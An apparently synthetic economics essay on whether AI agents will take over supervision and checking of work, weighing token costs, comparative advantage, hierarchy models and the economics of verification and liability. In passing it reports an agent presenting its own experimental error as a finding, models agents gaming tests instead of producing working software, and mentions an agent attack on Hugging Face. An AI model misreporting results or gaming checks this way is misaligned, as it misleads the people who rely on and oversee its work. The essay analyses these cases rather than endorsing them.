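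The limits suggest that firms get less value from their tokens than the benchmarks imply. At a cost ratio of 3%, $300 would buy $10,000 worth of human work. If an engineer's agents reliably produced that much every day, the employer would have little reason to limit their use. Either the real ratio is much higher than 3% once failures and checking are included, or agents do a lot of work that no one would have paid a person to do. The second explanation fits Duthu's backlog of chores.

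*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks are already worth too little to justify paying for Fable 5.2. That is a reason to use a cheaper model, but it has little bearing on whether to hire a person.

### From execution to supervision

The third premise is false for self-contained tasks that an agent can complete and a machine can check. Agents cost far less than people for these tasks, and no plausible correction for failures or token prices would bring the costs close to equal. The fourth premise also fails here, even on Zhu's figures, because agents that start at 3% of the human cost remain far cheaper even if that ratio stops falling. For work that people have to check, an agent can cost more than a person, but most of that cost is human time. On large optimization budgets, people do better because they keep having ideas after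 the agent has run out, so the agent is limited by its ability rather than by token prices.

Plenty of office work is in this last category for now. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the kinds of tasks that Epoch's employees do, from graphic design to planning research. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. A person still has to find and fix the mistakes, which may take longer than the missing 35% suggests, because the agents may have met the easier requirements. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models reached the employee standard. Epoch does partly automate one job, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on its first attempt.

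None of these studies compares the cost of supervision by agents with the cost of supervision by people. METR's benchmark tasks don't require months of background. In the speedrun, people had already decided what to improve, how to measure it and what counted as cheating, which is most of what a supervisor would do on such a project. In the Fable 5 pilot, the human participants did the supervising.

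The nearest evidence is about models' judgement, and it covers ability rather than cost. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November evaluations of public models. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In Hong and colleagues' example of how such work goes wrong, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models under test too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor who made that mistake could assign a whole team of agents to investigate a false finding.

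A proper test would have people and agents supervise the same group of working agents on the same project for several months, then compare what each project achieved for its total cost, including the consequences of bad decisions. The supervising agent that works from notes costs about $16 a day, $1,184 less than the person. But a dozen Opus 5.5 agents cost about $1,380 for an eight-hour day, so if the cheaper supervisor misdirects them for one day, the firm loses more than it saved on supervision that day.

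## Which work the costs would leave to people

If agents that can supervise stay expensive, as the cost argument predicts, firms would have a reason to keep people, but they would still have to decide what those people should do. They could have people direct the agents, or give people the tasks that don't justify the cost of running an agent.

### When the agent is better at both jobs

Under comparative advantage, each task goes to whoever gives up the least other work by doing it. Suppose a firm has one person and enough computing power to run one agent, and each works eight hours a day. Between them, they must review 16 proposed software changes a day, and the firm wants them to fix as many bugs as possible in the remaining time. In an hour, the person can review two changes or fix one bug. The agent can review four changes or fix ten bugs, and its work is just as good.

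If the agent does the reviews, they take four hours, and it fixes 40 bugs in the other four. The person fixes eight, which makes 48. If the person does the reviews, they take the whole day, and the agent fixes 80 bugs. The firm should therefore have the person review, which is the outcome the cost argument relies on. The agent is twice as fast at reviewing, but it gives up two and a half bug fixes for each review it does, while the person gives up only half of one.

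If the agent can review 40 changes an hour instead of four, however, the 16 reviews take it 24 minutes, and it can fix 76 bugs in the rest of the day. With the person's eight, that makes 84, which is better than 80. The firm should now have the agent review and the person fix bugs, even though the agent fixes bugs ten times as fast and computing is as scarce as before. These numbers may be more realistic than the first set for any supervision that agents can do well, because agents read quickly and a supervising agent that runs only when an event triggers it needs little computing.

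The theory doesn't guarantee a good wage either. If the firm can rent more computing, it has no reason to pay the person more than an agent would cost for the same work. In the second case, an agent could fix the person's eight bugs in 48 minutes, which would cost $11.52 at the busy Opus 5.5 agent's rate of $14.40 an hour. Paying the person $1,200 a day would make sense only if an agent-hour cost at least $1,500. In the first case, where the person does the reviews, an agent-hour would have to cost at least $300.

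### Workers, solvers and exceptions

The example has only one person and one agent. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models a whole economy in which people differ in how much they know and every firm can choose between people and agents. It starts from an existing theory of why firms have hierarchies. In that theory, workers take on jobs such as drafting a contract or helping a customer, and each job contains a problem whose difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1. A worker with knowledge *z* can solve every problem easier than *z*, so *z* is also the share of problems the worker can solve alone.

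When a problem is too hard, the worker can pass it to a solver, who does no routine work and deals only with these exceptions. Each request takes up a fraction *h* of the time that a job takes, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Since a worker passes on a share 1 − *z* of problems, one solver can support

*n*(*z*) = 1/(*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. If *h* is one half, that means four workers who can solve half their problems, or 20 who can solve 90%.

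Ide and Talamàs then add computing, which firms can turn into any number of identical agents with knowledge *z*AI. An agent can be a worker or a solver, or it can work alone. There is so much computing that some agents have to work alone, and competition sets the price of an agent at what it produces that way. If each solved problem is worth one unit, the price is *z*AI. Someone with more knowledge than the AI, *s*, who supervises agents earns

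*n*(*z*AI) × (*s* − *z*AI)

and someone with less knowledge, *z*, who does routine work and takes questions to an AI solver earns

*z*AI × (1 − *h*(1 − *z*)).

In the resulting economy, workers know at most as much as the AI, and solvers know at least as much. A person who knows less than an agent can't usefully supervise it, because they can't solve any problem that the agent can't. These people do routine work instead. They stay employed because computing is scarce, in the sense that there are more jobs to do than people and agents can get through, but this scarcity doesn't move them into supervisory roles.

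The table shows the formulas' results for the values Ide and Talamàs use in their illustrations, with people's knowledge spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *h* equal to one half.

| | No AI | AI that solves 42.5% of problems | AI that solves 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People doing routine work in a team | 76.4% | 42.5% | 85.0% |
| People working alone | 0% | 10.8% | 0% |
| People supervising people | 23.6% | 16.7% | 10.2% |
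| People supervising agents | 0% | 30.0% | 4.8% |
| Agents per human supervisor | none | 3.5 | 13.3 |
| Pay of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Pay of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The weaker AI competes with routine workers and pushes many people up into supervision, while the stronger AI competes with supervisors and pushes people down from that role. The share of people who supervise agents falls from 30% with the weaker AI to under 5% with the stronger one, even though the stronger AI costs twice as much (0.85 instead of 0.425). Agents in the last column are more expensive because they are more capable, and more capable agents need fewer supervisors.

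Knowing slightly more than the agents isn't enough to make supervising them worthwhile. With the stronger AI, a person who can solve 90% of problems would earn only 0.67 by supervising agents, but 0.90 by working alone and slightly more than that by supervising other people. A person whose knowledge matches the AI's always loses, and in the last column their pay falls from 1.00 to 0.85. The least knowledgeable people lose from the weaker AI because the best supervisors switch from supervising them to supervising agents, but they gain from the stronger AI because it gives them cheap help.

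Some early evidence supports the middle column. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of job advertisements that found fewer postings for entry-level office work after the release of ChatGPT, and more for executives and other roles that need a lot of knowledge. They also cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers said automated document review had freed juniors for client work. Both are about much weaker AI than firms have now, so neither shows which column describes 2026.

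### What the result depends on

The rule that nobody supervises an agent with more knowledge depends on measuring knowledge on a single scale. *The Turing Valley* (2024) presents a related model with two kinds of knowledge, in which people and agents can't be ranked. Suppose a law firm's agent can solve 95% of problems about case law but only 40% of problems about what a client will tolerate, while a junior lawyer can solve 45% and 80%. If the two kinds of problem are equally common, the agent knows more on average. But if people and agents find the same problems hard within each kind, the lawyer can still solve about 60% of the problems the agent can't, and the agent can solve two thirds of those the lawyer can't.

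People could therefore supervise agents, or agents could supervise people. Which arrangement is better depends on who should try a problem first, how long each referral takes, and whether people or computing is scarcer at the firm. This is the best theoretical case for human supervisors of very capable agents, but it holds only if people continue to know something important that agents don't, however expensive agents are.

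The model's results also depend on how much computing is available. Ide and Talamàs give a condition that guarantees some agents will have no human partner. With the values in the table, it is met at about 2.2 full-time agents per person. That would be 220 million agents for the roughly 100 million American knowledge workers alone, and Epoch estimates that all the world's AI chips are equivalent to 140 to 720 million full-time workers. So there may not yet be enough computing to meet the condition. If there isn't, the price of computing could rise above what an agent produces alone, and everyone who works with agents would earn less than the formulas give. People who know less than the agents still couldn't supervise them, because they couldn't solve the problems that the agents pass on.

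At the other extreme, there could be more computing power than work for it to do. Ide and Talamàs find that everyone who knows less than the AI would then be unemployed. The most knowledgeable people would still handle the problems the AI can't solve.

The assumption that workers always realize when they are stuck is more doubtful. The solver in this model waits for questions, but in Epoch's pilot experiment GPT-6 Astra had no question to ask because it had mistaken its own error for a discovery. A real supervisor has to look for mistakes that no one reports, which takes far longer than answering questions, so a person could probably supervise fewer agents than the table suggests.

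The model also takes everyone's knowledge as given. But the 4.8% who can supervise the stronger AI had to learn how, and people often learn through the routine work that agents would compete for. If fewer people do that work, fewer will know more than the AI.

In this model, people wouldn't be in charge even if governments forbade agents to work on their own. When Ide and Talamàs examine an AI that can only give advice, people do all the routine work, and the least knowledgeable take their hard problems to the AI. Those people earn more than they would with fully autonomous agents, though the economy produces less.

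### When computing can do all work

Agents may be unable to do some human work for a long time, but in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo considers what would happen if computing could eventually do all economically valuable work. Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which are essential for continued economic growth, and supplementary work, which is not. As computing expands, firms automate every bottleneck but may leave some supplementary work to people because computing has better uses.

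Wages then approach the value of the computing it would take to do the same work. The $11.52 wage in the earlier example follows from the same reasoning, although it would be higher if computing were worth more in other uses. People can keep earning, but their share of total income shrinks towards zero, because the supply of computing keeps growing while the supply of human work doesn't.

In an economy where agents do most of the work, directing them well is surely a bottleneck. Restrepo's account therefore implies that firms would eventually automate supervision and leave people the work that isn't essential to growth. That is nearly the opposite of the cost argument's prediction, though both start from the idea that computing is too valuable to use on everything.

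The economist Ben Jones disagrees with Restrepo about bottlenecks. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, he argues from the history of innovation that automation never takes over everything and always creates new bottlenecks that only humans can clear. That history is real, but it mostly involves machines that couldn't make judgements at all. It is a better guide to the next few years, when agents will still be unable to do many things, than to the situation Restrepo describes. Restrepo's result is about the long run and doesn't establish how long people would keep doing the bottleneck work before then.

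### The case that agents create more human work

People who use agents heavily often report having more to do. Every's *After Automation* (2026) argues this from the experience of a media and software company with almost 30 employees. The company uses agents for coding, writing, design and customer service, and AI answers 95% of the essay writer's work email, though the writer still reviews it. Staff call the usual arrangement a sandwich. A person decides what the agent should do, the agent does it, and a person judges the result and finds the next task.

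According to the essay, some of the extra work comes from maintaining agents. At first every employee had a personal agent, but the agents became outdated when their owners lost interest, so the company moved to shared agents that engineers look after. One automation that makes slide presentations needs 24 sets of instructions and 18 scripts. More work comes from people using agents to attempt tasks outside their own field. When the operations staff submit code, an engineer has to review it, and when engineers draft articles, an editor has to fix them. OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, had received over 44,000 proposed code changes by mid-May 2026.

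Cost plays almost no part in this account. A slide presentation costs $62 in tokens, as much as 25 minutes of work by a person paid $150 an hour. In one week, the customer service agent closed 81 of 202 conversations without a person, and nothing suggests that people handled the rest because of cost.

An essay from Every goes further and argues that human experts will always be needed, though it limits this claim to expert knowledge work. Models learn from work people have already done, so everyone gets similar output, and customers start to want something different. An expert can see what a particular customer or piece of software needs now, while a model can take up that point of view only after someone prompts it.

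The reports of extra work are believable, but they don't show that it will be permanent. How many supervisors a firm needs depends on how much more work it takes on. Suppose execution takes up 80% of a job and deciding takes up 20%. If agents take over all the execution, each person can run five projects instead of one. A firm with five people and five projects could then keep one person, or it could keep all five and run 25 projects. Every appears to have done something like the second. A firm whose customers don't want five times as much would keep one supervisor, who could also truthfully report being busier than ever.

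An agent also doesn't need a human to prompt it. Groth's orchestrator prompted other agents, and a company could give an agent access to customers' messages as they arrive. Someone still has to care how the project turns out, but that person needn't be an expert in the work or spend the day reviewing it. Results on Every's own benchmark, a major software rewrite, also suggest that the boundary between people's work and agents' work is moving. GPT-5.5 scored 62, while senior engineers score in the high 80s or low 90s, and the essay predicts that models will reach that range within a year. People can always set a harder problem, as the essay points out, but employers pay to solve the problems they have, and some of those don't get harder.

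### What keeps people in supervision now

Cost, missing context and missing ability could each explain why people still supervise agents. OpenAI is a good place to test the cost explanation because it has unusually easy access to computing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day, almost six times the $1,200 daily cost of the researcher. Across the research organization, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

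A company that spends this much on agents could easily add a supervising agent for $16 a day. Yet people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up very little of the text its agents produced, though that would be true even if they did a lot of planning, because canceling a project takes only a sentence. Price is probably not why people keep these roles. More likely reasons are that the agents lack the ability and that OpenAI keeps people there as a matter of policy, since it says it wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision.

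OpenAI also measured how often its agents needed help, using an AI classifier to judge tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI takes this as evidence that agents still need a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks.

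The figure shows that people were involved, but not how much of their time it took. One intervention might be a single sentence that supplies a missing file name, while another might rescue an experiment that was heading for the wrong answer. The published figure combines the two, although the first makes up for missing context and the second for a lack of ability. It also doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded without help.

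Some supervisory work is already moving to agents. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, apparently without moving to another channel with human helpers. In Ide and Talamàs's terms, the people giving help were solvers, and researchers began taking their exceptions to an AI instead. This work was troubleshooting, where it is usually obvious whether the answer worked.

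Epoch's tests of models on its own work show a similar divide. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or inferring a pattern from examples. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put too much into a chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. In Hong's November test, even the two models that scored highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities fell short of the employee standard.

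These failures are hard to blame on inference costs, because Epoch judged the quality of the work rather than its price. Missing context could explain some of them, since Epoch's employees know things about Epoch that no prompt contains. But the model failed at the chart even though it had been given the examples.

A newer benchmark gave models all the information they needed and tested whether they could use it. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes projects that would take several weeks, with the relevant facts scattered across thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Fable 5, the best model tested, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, and no model met even half the requirements on 31 of the 91 tasks. Meeting every requirement is a strict standard that many employees might miss too. Still, the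 result suggests that access to a company's whole archive would not by itself make an agent a good supervisor, because the agent would also have to work out, for example, which of two contradictory emails still applies.

Lack of ability in AI is therefore the best explanation of why people still do the judgement work in supervision, and a large part of that lack is difficulty using context. The gap probably won't last in its present form. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on a benchmark of real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The share that AI completed to a standard a paying client would accept rose from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 15.8% with Fable 5. That still leaves more than four fifths of the projects to people, but if supervisors are needed because AI lacks ability, their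 position depends far more on results like these than on the price of tokens.

### Choosing what to want

Setting goals differs from the other supervisory functions because part of it isn't a service to be hired out to whoever charges least. Someone renovating a kitchen may hire a designer to suggest layouts and a builder to estimate what each would cost, and a cheap agent might do both jobs better. But the homeowner still decides what they want, because the kitchen and the money are theirs.

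An agent's hourly price gives a company's owner no reason to hand over the choice of the company's goals or to keep it. An agent could propose a hundred products, forecast their sales and rank them, and the owner might prefer its ranking to a manager's because the agent has read every customer complaint. But a ranking needs a standard, such as profit over five years, profit without layoffs, or the survival of a family business. Agents can help the owner think through these choices and predict which one the owner will be happy with later. Comparative advantage doesn't settle who should choose either, because it only explains how to divide up work towards a goal that someone has already chosen.

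Ide and Talamàs's model doesn't explain where jobs come from. Its workers and solvers only carry them out. The model can therefore show that a person with little knowledge won't solve the problems that agents pass up the hierarchy, but not that the person can't own the firm. An owner who knows less than every agent in the firm could still decide what the firm is for, as the owners of hospitals and airlines do now without being surgeons or pilots.

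An owner's right to choose goals protects far fewer people than the cost argument implies. Most people who set goals at work do so for someone else. A product manager who decides what a team should build next tries to work out what the company's owners would want, given facts about customers that the owners don't have time to learn. The owners can buy that service from an agent once an agent does it well enough. In a firm with one owner and a thousand employees, the owner would keep the right to choose the goals even if agents took over every decision the employees now make on the owner's behalf.

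## Whether firms will pay people to check agents' work

An owner who keeps the right to choose a company's goals still has to find out whether the agents' work serves those goals. For each piece of work, the firm can either pay a person to check it or use it unchecked. Which is cheaper depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much damage its errors do.

### When a check is worth its price

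A check pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the check

If a person paid $150 an hour spends half an hour checking each of an agent's outputs, each check costs $75. If the agent gets 5% of its outputs wrong and the person catches 60% of those errors, checking catches an error in 3% of outputs. The checks are then worth paying for only if the damage from an uncaught error, minus the cost of repairing the output, is more than $75/0.03 = $2,500. A wrong figure could easily do that much damage in a bid for a large contract, but probably not in a memo that three people skim.

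The agent's price isn't part of the rule. It affects whether the firm uses an agent at all, but once the output exists, the firm has paid for it whether or not anyone checks it. A firm that would skip checking an output that cost $100 would also skip checking one that cost $1, if the error rate and the possible loss were the same.

Cheaper agents do give firms more to check. Checking 20 outputs a day costs $1,500, while checking 200 costs $15,000 and takes reviewers 100 hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents can write more code. The extra outputs are also likely to matter less. When the price of an agent's work falls from $50 to $1 per task, a firm can start delegating tasks worth only $20, and mistakes in those will rarely cost $2,500. The share of work that people check would then fall even if the rule and the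 reviewer's pay stayed the same.

AI work may also take longer to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. If each round takes equally long, the $75 check costs $84, and an error has to cost about $2,800 to justify the check.

### Better agents need less checking

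A reviewer can also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If an uncaught error costs *c* minutes and a caught one takes *R* minutes to repair, the best checking time for an agent with error rate *q* is

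*V* = *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*₀), where *q*₀ = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

Checking isn't worthwhile when the agent's error rate is below *q*₀. In Lijo's example, *κ* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so *q*₀ is 0.85%. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time needs about 12 minutes of checking per output, one that is wrong 5% of the time needs 9, and one that is wrong 1% of the time needs less than one. In all three cases, 0.85% of the outputs still contain an error after checking. A better agent therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its own error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking stops.

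To be 95% confident that an agent has reached that point, a firm would have to audit 352 outputs of the same kind and find no errors, and it would have to start again with each new model. If the firm guesses instead, and the reviewer believes an agent is wrong 1% of the time when the true figure is 10%, the reviewer seems to save 12 minutes per output, but 8.5% of outputs go out with errors. Including the damage from those errors, the firm loses about 33 minutes per output compared with proper checking.

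Thorough review also limits what a firm can gain from fast, cheap agents. Using figures from GDPval, Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, the review time alone caps GPT-5's speedup at 3.6-fold. A firm whose competitors skip the review will be tempted to skip it too.

### Why work may go unchecked

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the amount of unchecked work to grow. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge increase. The cost of verifying the result is

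cost to verify = *w* × *t*/*S*

where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. For a programming error that a compiler catches, *t* is a few milliseconds. For a bad investment it can be years. Firms automate a task when the agent costs less than the wage, and they verify the result when that costs less than a budget *B*, the most they are willing to pay.

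Cheaper computing makes more tasks worth automating but doesn't make any of them cheaper to verify. Firms use agents for the unverifiable tasks anyway, because they keep the savings and bear only part of the damage. Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting harm as

(1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*

where *τ* is how closely the agents follow human intentions, *s* is the share of their work that firms can afford to verify, and *L* is the total amount of agent labour. Even if *τ* and *s* don't change, ten times as many agents do ten times as much harm.

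This result depends a lot on the core model's assumption that *w* and *B* are fixed. A firm that followed the checking rule would raise *B* whenever an error became more expensive, and in an extension where firms choose *B*, it does rise with their liability and with the number of agents they run. Wages could change too. If competition from agents halved a reviewer's pay to $75 an hour, the half-hour check would cost $37.50 and would be worth paying for if an error would cost more than $1,250. Catalini and colleagues expect top experts' pay to rise instead, and it may rise faster than their experience shortens the work.

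The model's treatment of time is less convincing. Multiplying the wage by *t* makes a check on a five-year investment very expensive, even if reading the proposal takes an afternoon. The justification is that the reviewer remains responsible until the outcome is known. But responsibility for a bad outcome should be counted as part of the loss, and a larger loss is a reason to check more. Slow feedback probably weakens the case for checking by making reviewers worse, because someone who waits years to learn whether a plan worked gets little practice at recognizing bad ones. If the share of errors caught fell from 60% to 10%, the $75 check would pay for itself only when an error would cost more than $15,000.

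### When the employee decides

The employee who reviews an AI's outputs often decides how carefully to read them. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who chooses whether to give a task to an AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. In the paper's main example, the employee succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the institution, which also bears 30% of the cost of the employee's effort.

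Suppose an employee is so bad at spotting the AI's mistakes that checking isn't worth the trouble. Delegating lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss of 1.4 units for the employee. If doing a task by hand takes 1.3 units of effort, the employee does every task by hand. If it takes 1.5, the employee delegates every task and checks none. This small difference in effort changes the employee's behaviour completely because if one task is worth delegating, so are all the others like it. When the employee delegates, the institution loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate and saves 0.45 in effort, leaving it 2.15 units worse off.

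A better AI can lead more employees to delegate their work to it. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, an employee loses only 0.7 units by delegating, so a poor checker who spends 1 unit of effort per task stops doing the work by hand. The institution loses 1.3 units and saves 0.3. Employees who are good at checking become more valuable because they can use the AI and correct it.

If delegating gets harder the more someone does it, some employees delegate only part of their work and the jumps are less abrupt. Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to data from a clinician reading chest X-rays, but only to show how to fit it, so evidence that employees behave this way has to come from elsewhere. One remedy in the model is to reward checking directly, which leads more employees to check. This requires the institution to see the checking, and it is much easier to see that someone opened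 a document than that they thought about it.

### Losses that fall on other firms

Suppose an error costs the firm $2,000 and other firms $3,000. With the 5% error rate and the 60% catch rate, a check that costs $75 prevents an average of $150 of damage, but only $60 of that would have fallen on the firm. The firm skips the check, although the economy as a whole would gain from it.

Firms don't always buy too little checking in the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. Each firm has an agent that divides its computing capacity between useful work and raising a score the owner doesn't care about, for example by passing a performance test without producing working software. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes chasing the score less rewarding.

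If the agents' misbehaviour harms only their own firms, owners buy slightly too much verification because each expects to hire workers at the current wage. When every firm verifies more, the agents do more useful work, the firms compete for the same workers, and wages rise. The agents' useful work then becomes less profitable, so they return to it less than the owners expected. People would be better off if all firms cut verification slightly.

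The result can change when diverted capacity also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. Pinter's example of harm spreading beyond one company is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When risk is shared, one firm's verification protects all the others, but no owner takes that into account. Lower shared risk also makes useful work more attractive to agents everywhere, because firms expect to keep more of their profits. These benefits may not outweigh the effect on wages, so Pinter can't say in general that owners buy too little verification, even when risk is shared. In the model, though, moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification helps when risk is shared, because the agents divert less and the firms don't lose useful output.

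Neither result is a prediction about human jobs, because verification in Pinter's model costs money but requires no labour, so firms could buy all of it as software.

### Cheaper checks and costlier errors

Firms can use AI checkers, check only some outputs, or build tests that make errors easy to see. Each option changes a different part of the checking rule, as the illustrative cases in the table show.

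| Situation | Error rate the person faces | Share caught | Cost of the person's check | Check pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 60% | $75 | $2,500 |
| An AI checker has already caught 80% of the errors | 1% | 60% | $75 | $12,500 |
| The riskiest fifth of the outputs | 17% | 60% | $75 | $735 |
| The other four fifths | 2% | 60% | $75 | $6,250 |
| Good tests shorten the check to five minutes | 5% | 60% | $12.50 | $417 |

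AI checkers cost so little that they can be worth using even when errors do little damage. If 5% of an agent's tasks contain an error, a checker that costs $1 per task and catches 30% of the errors is worth running wherever an error costs more than $67. But the more errors AI checkers catch, the fewer are left for people to find, so firms could end up with much better checking and far fewer human checkers.

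Agents already do much of the code review in some software projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines code changes that agents and people proposed to the same projects. About 71% of the agents' changes received a recorded review, and agents were the only reviewers for 58% of those. People left a recorded review on about 30% of the agents' changes, though they may have read others without commenting. Agents were also the only reviewers for 53% of the reviewed changes that people wrote, so the lack of recorded human review isn't limited to agents' work.

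Approval still matters in some projects. In the five that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares, people merged only 12% of the agents' changes that no third party had approved. Of the human-written changes without such approval, 61% were merged, mostly by the people who wrote them. At Anthropic, review agents comment on nearly every internal code change but don't approve any, according to *Who Approved This?* (2026).

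The evidence on whether AI checkers work is mixed. Lijo had an AI reviewer compare AI-written briefs with company filings. When given the true error rate, the reviewer checked either almost everything or almost nothing, switching near the point where checking became worthwhile. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may miss the same errors as the agent it checks, so using one could make a firm more confident but less safe. They assume a large penalty for this overlap but don't measure it.

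Sampling can help when errors have a common cause. Checking a random tenth of the outputs cuts the cost of checking by nine tenths, but it catches only a tenth as many unrelated errors. But if finding one fault lets the firm correct ten outputs, the $75 check pays for itself when each error costs more than $250.

Checking only the riskiest outputs usually helps more. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 outputs have the 17% error rate in the table and that each error costs $3,000. Checking all 1,000 costs $75,000 and catches 30 errors, while checking only the risky 200 costs $15,000 and catches 20. Checking the other 800 would therefore cost $60,000 and prevent only $30,000 in losses, so the firm should check just the 200, which reduces the human work from 500 hours to 100.

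Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, apply the same idea to each step of an agent's work:

cost per case = *a* × all steps + (*h* − *a*) × steps sent to a person + *λ* × errors in the other steps

where *a* is the cost of a step that the agent takes alone, *h* is the cost of one that a person handles, and *λ* is the loss per error. A step goes to a person if it has few precedents, if past decisions varied a lot, or if a lot of money is at stake. They tried this on a company's records of 251,734 purchases. A simulated agent's accuracy on later cases was, on average, within 3.4 percentage points of what the earlier records predicted. But that agent simply chose the most common next step, so a language model may go wrong in places that old records don't reveal.

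A firm without such records can ask the AI how confident it is. Ahuja (2026) tested this in *The Checking Problem* on six kinds of financial document work, with a limit of 1% on the errors left after review. Without a stated confidence, a person had to review all the work. When the AI cited its sources and stated its confidence, a person had to review only 49% of it, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 tests. Having the AI check its own work lowered that share only to 44%, took nearly twice as long and stayed within the limit in 16 tests. How well the method works also depends on the task. For summaries of public filings, the AI's confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right from wrong.

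Tests and clear evidence are the most dependable way to get more checking done. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites experiments in which people engaged more with AI output when checking took less effort. In Lijo's model, halving the time it takes to find an error also halves the share of outputs released with errors. A better agent doesn't reduce that share until checking stops. But once a test gives a clear pass or fail, a machine can run it. Catalini and colleagues count such a test as automated work, so people verify only what nobody has yet learned to measure.

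### Liability and insurance

Liability increases the firm's loss from an error in the checking rule. Suppose an error does $5,000 of damage and a check costs $75. If the firm has to pay 40% of the damage, it loses $2,000 and skips the check. If it has to pay 60%, it loses $3,000 and pays for the check. Firms can already be liable for what their AI does. Pal and Bhattacharya cite Air Canada, which was held liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares.

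The argument that liability leads to more checking is sound, but the evidence for it is theoretical. A firm facing a large liability could also buy an AI checker or stop using the agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people can't monitor every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of using it, and that the law will therefore have to hold agents themselves accountable as well.

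Insurance can reduce checking. Suppose the firm bears the full $5,000 but has a policy that pays everything above the first $1,000. A $75 check now saves the firm only $30 on average, so it stops checking, even though each check would save the insurer an average of $120. Both would gain if the insurer took between $45 and $120 off the premium for each check, but the insurer would have to know that the checks were done and how much they reduced its losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds that existing proposals for liability and insurance leave out the method for estimating losses from an agent's behaviour. Without such a method, an insurer can't tell how large a discount to offer.

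### What remains of the post when agents get cheaper

Suppose a firm employs a supervisor at $1,200 a day because an equally good agent costs $3,000. If the agent's cost falls fivefold in a year, to $600, the firm no longer has that reason to keep the person. The lower price doesn't make errors more damaging or people better at finding them, so the firm has no new reason to pay for human checks and would keep only those that were already worth paying for.

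If the supervisor's team produces 40 outputs a day and four of them justify a half-hour check, the supervisor has two hours of checking to do. The firm could combine the checks from four such teams into one full-time job and cut the other three. All four jobs would survive if cheaper agents led each team to produce 400 outputs a day and a tenth still justified a check, because each team would then need two and a half people to do the checking. But much of the extra work is likely to be low-stakes, and the agents will probably make fewer mistakes. If the error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, an error would have to cost $125,000 instead of $12,500 to justify a check.

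The remaining reviewers may also get worse at the job. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, people gain experience by doing routine work and lose it at a steady rate. Suppose agents take over 80% of the routine work and experience fades by about 10% a year. After five years, reviewers have 69% of their original experience, so a check that used to cost $75 costs $109, and an error has to cost about $3,650 to justify it. Eventually they have 20%, and the check costs $375. Firms could prevent this by paying for simulated practice, but a firm that expects to cut a job soon has little reason to train the person doing it. The reviewers' corrections also become training data that helps agents do the work without them.

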